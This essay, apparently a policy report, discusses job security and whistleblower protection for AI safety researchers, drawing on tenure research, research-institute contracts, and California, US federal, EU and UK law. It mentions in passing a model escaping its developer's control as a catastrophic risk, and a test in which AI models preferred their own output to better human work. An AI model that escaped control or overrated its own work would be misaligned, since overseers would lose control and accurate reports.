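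Law firms offer some further evidence. For most of the twentieth century, large American firms made junior lawyers partners after about six to ten years or dismissed them. Since the early 1980s, many have kept some lawyers permanently without making them partners. Using a directory from 1996 and 1997, Gorman found that up-or-out rules were less common in firms with more complex work. Ghosh and Waldman think complex work requires more firm-specific knowledge, in which case the finding would support their theory, but they call the evidence only suggestive. They also mention a laboratory experiment that supported Kahn and Huberman's theory, although ordinary promotion worked better than that theory predicted.

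An up-or-out rule would probably do little for safety researchers who publish. Other companies can read their papers and make offers, so an employer that understates their worth risks losing them even without the rule. A researcher whose best work is confidential is more at risk of being undervalued, but probably also knows more about the company's own models, and that knowledge would be wasted if a strict rule forced them out.

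Both theories also depend on a real chance of promotion. If the UK AI Security Institute has only two permanent posts for six good temporary appointees, four of them will eventually have to leave, even if it judges them honestly. An up-or-out rule is useful because the employer promises to promote people who do good work, and the institute could not make that promise to all six.

### Research before and after tenure

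*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. It counted each person's papers from five years before tenure to five years after.

The average number of papers rose steeply during probation and peaked in the year before tenure. It then stayed near the peak in fields that mostly rely on laboratories and large teams, including biology, chemistry and computer science, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. Very few people in any field stopped publishing. Computer science is probably the best guide to experimental safety research, but theoretical safety work may have more in common with mathematics.

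In the laboratory fields, most people published more papers a year after tenure than before. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because the earlier average includes the slow first years of probation. Professors in these fields lead groups of students and postdocs, whose careers depend on publishing. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the way a field organises its work may help explain why output holds up.

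New topics helped keep output high after tenure. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped an old one, though nearly all continued with at least one earlier topic. Papers on old topics became less frequent in every discipline, but in the laboratory fields, papers on new topics made up the difference.

The work also became slightly more novel. Tripodi and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. When they compared papers by the same person and adjusted for differences between subfields, a paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel after tenure. Adjusting instead for the journal that published the paper reduced the difference to 0.7 points. Novelty rose gradually, with no obvious jump at tenure.

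After tenure, a smaller share of academics' papers ranked among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, and the number of such papers generally fell too. Academics' most cited paper of the eleven years studied was more likely to come before tenure than after it. When academics took up a new topic, their papers on it were cited more than their later papers on old topics, but less than their papers from before tenure.

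We would expect more novel papers and fewer highly cited ones if secure professors took more risks, but they might also have become less careful or less driven. The pattern does not show that society gains from the change, though a few of the novel papers may turn out to be very important after the study's citation data end.

### What the comparisons can show

Research output can also change with age, so Tripodi and colleagues checked whether age or tenure explained the pattern. They compared people who received tenure at different times, from six to fourteen years after their doctorate. In each group, output rose until about the time of tenure and then levelled off, so age is unlikely to be the cause.

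They also compared the tenured academics with several groups who had not received tenure in those years:

- people with doctorates from the same year and field who did not have tenure by the end of the study
- people with American doctorates who moved to Britain, France or Germany
- people with American doctorates who worked for US government agencies, such as national laboratories
- colleagues at two large research universities whose jobs could not lead to tenure

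Output changed smoothly in all these groups, without the sharp break around tenure. The comparisons make it likely that the tenure system has something to do with the timing of that break. But Tripodi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons can't show what would have happened if the same people had never faced a tenure decision, because people who choose and win tenure-track jobs may differ from those who don't.

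Luck could also explain part of the fall in highly cited work. Suppose the candidates are all equally able and a university gives tenure to the half with the better six-year records. In the units of the renewal model, the winners' records would be about 0.33 above their true ability by chance. Their results would drop by that much after tenure, even if their effort and choice of projects stayed the same. The comparison groups can't rule this out because they weren't selected in the same way at the same moment. But luck would not explain why output climbs so steeply during probation.

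The main sample also leaves out everyone who failed to get tenure, so it can't show how many good researchers the up-or-out rule removed or whether they did valuable work elsewhere.

### Long terms and funded exits

Several leading biology institutes offer long terms but no tenure. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) gives new group leaders a five-year contract, which can be extended to nine years in total after a favourable review, according to its *Group leader recruitment*. Once they have the extension, they have no further renewal to work towards, much like judges on non-renewable terms.

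The Francis Crick Institute in London extended this model to about 12 years. Times Higher Education's *Crick Institute to give 12-year core funding to early career scientists* (2013) describes a plan for two six-year periods, with a review between them that would not use publication counts. Maternity leave would extend the term. Jim Smith, the institute's research director, said that two years away from work harms a career less in a 12-year term than in one of five or six years. The institute's *Early career group leaders* still gives 12 years as the typical stay.

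| Arrangement | Longest normal stay | Main decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure track | Until retirement | By the end of year six | Tenure, or one final year |
| EMBL group leader | Nine years | Review before the five-year contract ends | Departure by year nine |
| Crick early-career group leader | About 12 years | Review after six years, as planned in 2013 | Help with moving on |
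| Janelia group leader | Ten years | Review at five years | Departure by year ten |
| Howard Hughes investigator | No fixed limit | Review in each term | Renewal, or two funded years |

These terms also come with funding. Group leaders at Janelia, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research campus, get all their funding from the institute and do no teaching. They can hire two scientists in the first five years and four in the next five. A ten-year contract without such funding would offer much less freedom, because the researcher would still have to satisfy a grant committee every few years.

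Most scientists who leave such an institute seem to stay in research. According to EMBL's *Alumni Impact Report 2017*, 76 percent of the former scientific staff who answered a 2015 survey worked at a university or research institute. But only a third of the people invited took part, and those who had left science may have been less likely to reply. The figure also includes former students and postdocs as well as group leaders.

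Institutes like EMBL can require people to leave after nine years partly because universities elsewhere offer permanent jobs. Paul Nurse, then the Crick's director, said the Crick aimed to train group leaders and "then exporting them elsewhere". If every employer adopted nine-year terms, group leaders would have no permanent jobs to move to. An AI safety institute that copied the model would depend on companies, universities and other institutes to hire the people who left, ideally for safety work.

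Investigators who fail a review at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute can keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*. Those who leave early to continue their research at a host university can ask the institute to give the university what it would have spent on their salary and laboratory, up to $1.5 million. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can apply for a final five-year period instead of another review, but can't change their minds after applying.

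With such an exit, an investigator approaching a review can always count on at least two more years of support, whereas under an ordinary fixed-term contract the time left shrinks to almost nothing. The cost is moderate if the team rarely lets people go. A safety team of twenty that declined to renew two people a year, and gave each a funded final year, would add about a tenth to its salary bill but get another year of work from each of them.

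Rolling contracts give protection similar to tenure without a single large decision. Under a three-year rolling contract, the employer reviews the researcher every year and, if satisfied, resets the remaining time to three years. After a bad review the remaining time is not reset, so the researcher loses the job only after three bad reviews in a row.

In the renewal model, a researcher one unit above the bar has a 1.4 percent chance of losing a rolling-contract job within six years, compared with 8 percent under ordinary three-year contracts. But a researcher one unit below the bar also stays longer, for 4.3 years on average instead of 3.1. Rolling contracts therefore suit employers that hire carefully and would find it hard to replace good people. They also require the employer to extend contracts promptly, since a researcher whose manager forgets for two years has only one year left.

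### Limits on tenure in American states

By early 2026, at least five American states had passed laws weakening tenure at public universities: Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, North Dakota and Ohio, according to the American Historical Association's *AHA Advocacy Guide*. In February 2026, Oklahoma's governor ordered an end to tenure for new staff at regional universities and community colleges, and cut protections at research universities.

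Many of the changes require universities to review professors who already have tenure. North Dakota requires a review at least every five years, and Utah requires an annual review that includes student evaluations, according to The Hechinger Report. Arkansas lets administrators order a review at any time and then dismiss a professor or remove their tenure. A proposal to abolish tenure in Kansas narrowly failed.

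Ohio Revised Code (2025) also allows a university to order a review at any time if a professor has a documented and sustained record of significant underperformance. It forbids using permitted academic expression as a reason for the review. At Ohio State University, two failing ratings in the same area within three years trigger a review, and the penalties can include dismissal.

Such a rule can expose professors again to some of the bad luck that tenure protects them from. Suppose a good professor has a 10 percent chance each year of a failing research rating, perhaps because an experiment went wrong or a journal was slow. Over 20 years, the professor has about a 26 percent chance of getting two such ratings within a three-year period, which would trigger a review. A fair review would usually clear the professor, but the prospect of one could still discourage slow projects.

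The procedure matters at least as much as how often reviews happen. A Tennessee law of April 2026 gives one person disciplinary authority over professors and removes their colleagues from the process. Professors there may still have tenure in name, but they are no longer protected by having people who understand their work make the decision. Scholars at Risk (2026), a network that defends academic freedom, warns that this change increases the risk of bias and political interference.

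Oklahoma's order might eventually test Carmichael's theory, though not well. Professors who keep their tenure can still choose strong recruits without risk to themselves, so hiring should suffer only once people without tenure make most of the choices. Regional universities and community colleges also focus on teaching, and Carmichael sees no good case for tenure where staff only pass on existing knowledge.

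### The price of security

Tenure puts most of its pressure on people early in their careers. A candidate may have spent ten years on a doctorate, a postdoc and probation before one decision determines whether they can stay. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (2015) describes how law firms and other professional firms also combine up-or-out rules with extremely heavy workloads for junior staff. People often have young children during the years of greatest pressure.

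The rise in papers before tenure suggests that the pressure makes candidates more productive, but it also encourages them to choose projects they can finish in time. Under the 1940 statement, candidates are supposed to have the same academic freedom as their senior colleagues, yet one who publicly criticises a powerful professor may later need that professor's vote. If a safety team copied tenure, its most cautious researchers would therefore be among its newest, who may also have the freshest ideas.

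A university can't easily replace tenured professors whose skills have become less useful. Carmichael concedes that some stay long after replacing them with a younger person would have improved the department. If a group has 30 members who each stay for 30 years, it can fill one vacancy a year on average. With nine-year terms, it could fill more than three. AI safety methods can go out of date within a few years, so this problem would be worse there than in most academic fields. Many tenured academics take up new topics, but they choose the topics themselves. A company that urgently needs ten people to test a new model can't rely on volunteers.

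Critics also argue that tenure is an expensive way to protect free expression. One reply to Carmichael in Policy Options repeats a comparison of tenure to giving someone a Rolls-Royce so that they can use its cigarette lighter, and adds that Canadian academics already have a constitutional right to free speech and university codes on academic freedom. But a right to speak protects someone less if their employer can decline to renew their contract without giving a reason.

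Tenure can make jobs less secure for academics who don't have it. A tenured post commits a university to paying someone for decades, which gives it a reason to hire temporary teachers instead. The share of American academics who have tenure or are on the tenure track has fallen considerably since the 1970s, although the cost of tenure was probably only one of several causes.

When money runs short, people without tenure usually lose their jobs first. Late research grants in American laboratories similarly drove out postdocs and students but had no clear effect on professors. Suppose a safety institute with 20 equally paid staff has to cut four jobs. If everyone is equally exposed, each person has a 20 percent chance of losing their job. If ten have tenure, the chance rises to 40 percent for each of the other ten. Those ten will mostly be the newest staff, who have had the least time to show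 what they can do.

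## Protections for safety staff, existing and possible

AI companies do not appear to offer safety researchers anything like tenure, and American law does not protect them from dismissal over a failed project. The law does forbid dismissing people for speaking up in some cases, depending on what they said and to whom.

### California law

Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids retaliation against workers who tell the government or someone in the company about a breach of any law or regulation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important existing protection for staff at these companies. Its main weakness is that it covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous launch may be legal. An evaluator who tells a government agency that a new model could help someone make a biological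 weapon may have no protection under this section if the company has broken no rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects certain employees who reasonably believe that their company has broken the act's rules or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Gantt, writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, says a model that harmed users' mental health would probably not qualify.

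SB 53 covers employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" at companies that train the largest models. Someone who tests new models for cyber-attack abilities almost certainly qualifies. A researcher working on the theory of neural networks may not, and a product engineer who notices a dangerous flaw probably doesn't. The act also leaves out contractors and outside auditors. Fellows who receive a stipend instead of a salary may have no protection either.

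Even covered employees have to show why the company dismissed them. Another California law, SB 497, makes this easier for those who make reports under section 1102.5. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

### Bills in Congress

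Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the United States, whatever their role. It would protect them when they report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal a model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if that danger threatens fewer than 50 lives.

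A dismissed employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps in it. Because the bill requires that the company failed to respond properly, the company can defend itself by claiming that almost any response was adequate. The bill would neither let researchers keep their jobs while a case continues nor protect the visas of foreign staff.

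It also doesn't mention company shares. Gitau and colleagues give a median total pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, based on self-reported figures, with 44 to 57 percent of it in shares. Double back pay for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it included shares. The law on unvested shares is unsettled, so a researcher deciding whether to report a danger could not know which figure to expect.

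The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report, but would not stop companies from writing such agreements. Staff who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable may still obey it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends copying a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. That rule makes it illegal for a company even to impose an agreement that discourages reports to the commission, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty.

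Congress does not appear to have passed any of these protections by early December 2026. The last action that BillTrack50 (2025) lists for Grassley's bill is its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this is the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

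The Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections, but its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released it in June only as a discussion draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

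In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower protections. The House sent the bill to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the full House.

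The FRONTIER Act might weaken California's protections. It would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers, and its summary lists SB 53 as a target. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 would still apply. But SB 53 protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53's other rules, and those reports would lose their legal basis if Congress cancelled the rules.

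### European and British rules

The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants who report breaches of many EU laws. The AI Act extended this protection to breaches of its own rules from August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a dangerous test result may well be breaking the law.

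People can report within the company or to an authority. They can also go public if earlier reports led to no proper action or they have good reason to fear imminent danger. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has its own confidential reporting channel. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the office, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

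British law protects workers from their first day in the job if they report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The conditions are stricter for reports to anyone other than the employer or a regulator.

### Contact with an outside evaluator

If a company dismissed a researcher in California for telling an outside testing group about a flaw in an unreleased model, the researcher would probably have no whistleblower protection for that conversation, because the group belongs neither to the government nor to the company. The company might call the disclosure mishandling secrets, which is similar to the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing three researchers in October 2026.

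| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Reporting a legal but dangerous launch to a manager or authority | Telling an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | In force | Generally not protected | Not protected |
| California SB 53 | In force | Protected for covered staff if the risk is catastrophic | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Apparently not passed | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company responded badly | Probably not protected |
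| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Some protection | Probably not protected |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | No whistleblower section in the summary | No whistleblower section in the summary |
| EU directive | In force | Protected only if EU law may have been broken | Protected only in special cases |

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider it sensible for the federal bill to protect reports made to officials or within the company, but not those made to the media or watchdog groups. This limit reduces the risk that a disgruntled employee will give technical secrets to a competitor. But it leaves reports unprotected when they go to the specialists who may be best able to judge whether a danger is real.

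The researcher would have a stronger case if they had first reported the same flaw to a manager. Under the federal bill, it would then be enough to show that this report contributed to the dismissal, even if the conversation with the evaluator did too. The bill also protects people who assist an investigation. A lawyer might argue that this includes an outside investigation requested by the company, but a court could easily limit it to official ones.

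Two of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose could help. One would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including an evaluator's staff. The other would protect people who lawfully help a covered person make a report. Together, they might protect a company researcher who helps an evaluator prepare a warning to a regulator, but not one who discusses test results with the evaluator in the ordinary course of work.

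A company could solve much of this problem itself by listing in writing what staff may share with each evaluator. If it later accused someone of a leak, both sides could compare the messages with the list. The FRONTIER Act would make contact with outsiders more routine, because the largest developers would have to give licensed verification organisations access to unredacted records at any time. The company could still decide which employees could talk to those organisations.

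### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

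In December, the companies agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

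None of the reported commitments covers job security for the internal team. The January standards may add some protection, but the White House described them as standards for controls on models, not employment. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by renaming an existing team, keep its members employed at will, and reorganise it in February. The auditors may be under similar pressure, since a company that dislikes a harsh audit can hire a different auditor the next year.

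The board committee could become a useful safeguard if it also had a say in dismissals. It is already supposed to hear from the internal team directly, so it would notice if someone who had written a worrying report was suddenly gone. President Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say what powers it would have.

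Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are meant to control.

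Evaluators inside a company could see problems that never reach an outside auditor. Their freedom to report those problems would depend largely on who pays them and who can remove them. If the company chose them and could end their assignment, they would have much the same reasons as its own staff to soften a report.

### Six possible protections

A company could take several measures to protect its safety staff, but each addresses only some of the harms that insecure jobs cause.

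| Protection | Problem it mainly addresses | Who must agree | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed term of several years | Cautious research, and some chance exits | Company management | Take away the researcher's resources or wait for the term to end |
| Appraisal on a longer record | Chance exits | The head of safety and the personnel department | Give old results little weight |
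| Outside or board review of dismissals | Silence | The board | Close the team or press people to resign |
| Pay and vesting after dismissal | Silence and cautious research | Management and whoever approves share awards | Allege misconduct |
| Guaranteed team budget | Cautious research | The chief executive and the board | Count product work as safety work |
| Employment by an outside body | Silence | The outside body and the company, or legislators | Restrict access to models |

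In the renewal model, appraising staff on a longer record prevents most chance losses of good researchers. It is also the easiest of these measures to introduce, and the head of safety could largely do it without asking the board. Each project would need a written record, including why a failed experiment was worth trying, so that a new manager could judge work done under an old one. But a manager who wants to punish a researcher can find something to criticise in a long record too.

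A guaranteed term better protects slow projects, but if the contract guarantees only a salary, the company can still take away the researcher's computing time. The contract could treat a large cut in resources as a dismissal, which would let the researcher leave with compensation.

A team budget protects those resources directly if outsiders can check it. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it. A promise of a stated number of computing hours each quarter, with the board committee checking the records, would be harder to break quietly. A company could still label ordinary product testing as safety research and charge it to the same budget.

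Reviewing dismissals would protect people who deliver unwelcome findings, and data protection officers at EU institutions already have such a safeguard. A company's board committee could have 30 days to approve or reject a dismissal after reading both sides' accounts. The researcher should be able to answer the allegations in writing, because some directors may know only what management tells them. The review would also have to cover team closures, because a company could otherwise disband a five-person team to get rid of one member.

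Evaluators who work for an outside body don't depend on the company for a salary, but they do depend on it for access, and their own employer can also pressure them. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Outside employment would therefore work better if evaluators also had secure terms and could publish findings that their superiors rejected.

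### The cost of a year's pay

Suppose a company gives a year's pay to any safety researcher it dismisses. If everyone earns the same and the company dismisses 5 percent of the team each year, the payments cost 5 percent of the team's annual payroll. For a team of 40 with average total pay of $557,000, payroll is about $22.3 million, and two dismissals a year would cost about $1.1 million.

The cost falls to about 1.7 percent of payroll if the payments stop when the person finds another job and that takes four months on average. It could also rise, because some people who would have resigned may try to get dismissed instead. If 10 percent of the team normally resign each year and half of them manage to get dismissed, the cost rises to 10 percent of payroll.

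Closing the whole team would cost the full $22.3 million, twenty times as much as in a normal year. This would give a company a strong reason to move researchers to other posts instead of dismissing them. Payments on this scale could also ruin a small nonprofit, which would need to keep a reserve or offer three months' pay instead.

The protection would be worth a lot to individual researchers. If writing a harsh report raises someone's risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and dismissal would cost them $600,000 in lost pay and shares, the report has an expected cost to them of $60,000. A payment of $557,000 on dismissal would reduce that to $4,300. Even the much smaller severance payment in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment encouraged people to explore.

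Severance is also an alternative to long contracts for researchers who turn out to be unsuitable. In the renewal model, a weak researcher stays 1.9 years longer on three-year contracts than on one-year contracts. A year's salary as severance costs about half as much as employing that person for the extra time, though they would have done some useful work in it. Severance would not stop the company from losing good researchers by chance, but it would give them time to find another safety job.

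Companies will want to deny severance to people they dismiss for misconduct, which is reasonable, but a company could then easily avoid paying by alleging misconduct. The company could place the money with a third party until an independent arbitrator decides whether the allegation is true. The contract should also state that payment doesn't depend on a promise not to criticise the company. Otherwise severance could keep people quiet, as the threat to OpenAI employees' vested equity did.

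A rich company might still be willing to pay $557,000 to remove a critic before an important launch. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Severance protects the researcher's finances, while a large fine gives the company a reason not to retaliate.

### Secrecy, weak performance and changing priorities

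An AI company can't safely leave a suspected leaker with full access for months while a committee considers the case. An employee who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could hand a rival or a hostile government the product of enormous investment. LawAI also warns that publishing details of a dangerous ability could help someone reproduce it.

The company could immediately remove the access of a person under review and keep paying them until the review ends. If 5 percent of staff went through such a review each year and each case took three months, their pay during the reviews would come to about 1.25 percent of payroll. A colleague would have to take over any unfinished safety evaluation, and the suspended researcher's draft should go to the board committee. Otherwise, the company could stop an unwelcome report just by opening an investigation.

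An order to reinstate a researcher can restore their access more easily than their manager's trust. If the manager believes the researcher lied, the researcher may return to a salary but no meaningful work. Compensation is probably better then, unless the allegation was clearly false and the researcher can return to a different manager.

Weak performers are a serious problem for small teams because each one occupies a post that someone better could fill. Protection could begin after a two-year trial, followed by annual reviews of the whole record. The company could still dismiss someone for consistently poor work, but would have to show that the problem went beyond one failed project.

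Priorities also change quickly, and a team that planned to study one type of model may need to test a different one within weeks. A guaranteed job shouldn't give anyone a permanent right to a particular topic, but a company can use reassignment as punishment. The board committee could leave most transfers to managers and review only those that follow soon after a critical report.

### Forecasts of automated research

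Long job guarantees make less sense if AI systems will soon do most of the research. Someone who began a seven-year probationary period in 2027 would finish in 2034, and many forecasters expect AI to be able to replace leading AI researchers well before then.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast. These forecasts cover somewhat different events, but they still imply very different values for a long contract.

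This calculation assumes that the chance of automation is the same every year. If there is a 50 percent chance that it happens by the end of 2027, about the latest date that fits the AI Futures forecast, there is a 25 percent chance that human researchers are still needed after two years and less than a 2 percent chance after six. If the median date is 2040, the chance is about 90 percent after two years and nearly 75 percent after six. A two-year guarantee therefore keeps much more of its value under the earlier forecast than a six-year one does.

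A company could offer rolling two-year guarantees and extend them each year for as long as it still needed people. If AI then replaced a whole 40-person team, the company would owe at most about $45 million, compared with about $134 million under six-year guarantees. A company that had automated its research could probably afford either, but a nonprofit might not be able to.

Even if AI could do the research, people might still need to check it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Such weaknesses may soon disappear, but a company that lets AI check AI too early could miss serious mistakes.

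Faster progress weakens the case for protecting slow projects, because their results may arrive too late to be useful, but not the case for protecting honest reports. A company that can go from one model to a much stronger one in a few months has less time to correct a misleading safety assessment. Some researchers will also have to judge whether AI can do their jobs. Without a job guarantee, they have a personal reason to underestimate what AI can do, and their employer may be relying on that judgement to decide when the next model needs stricter controls.
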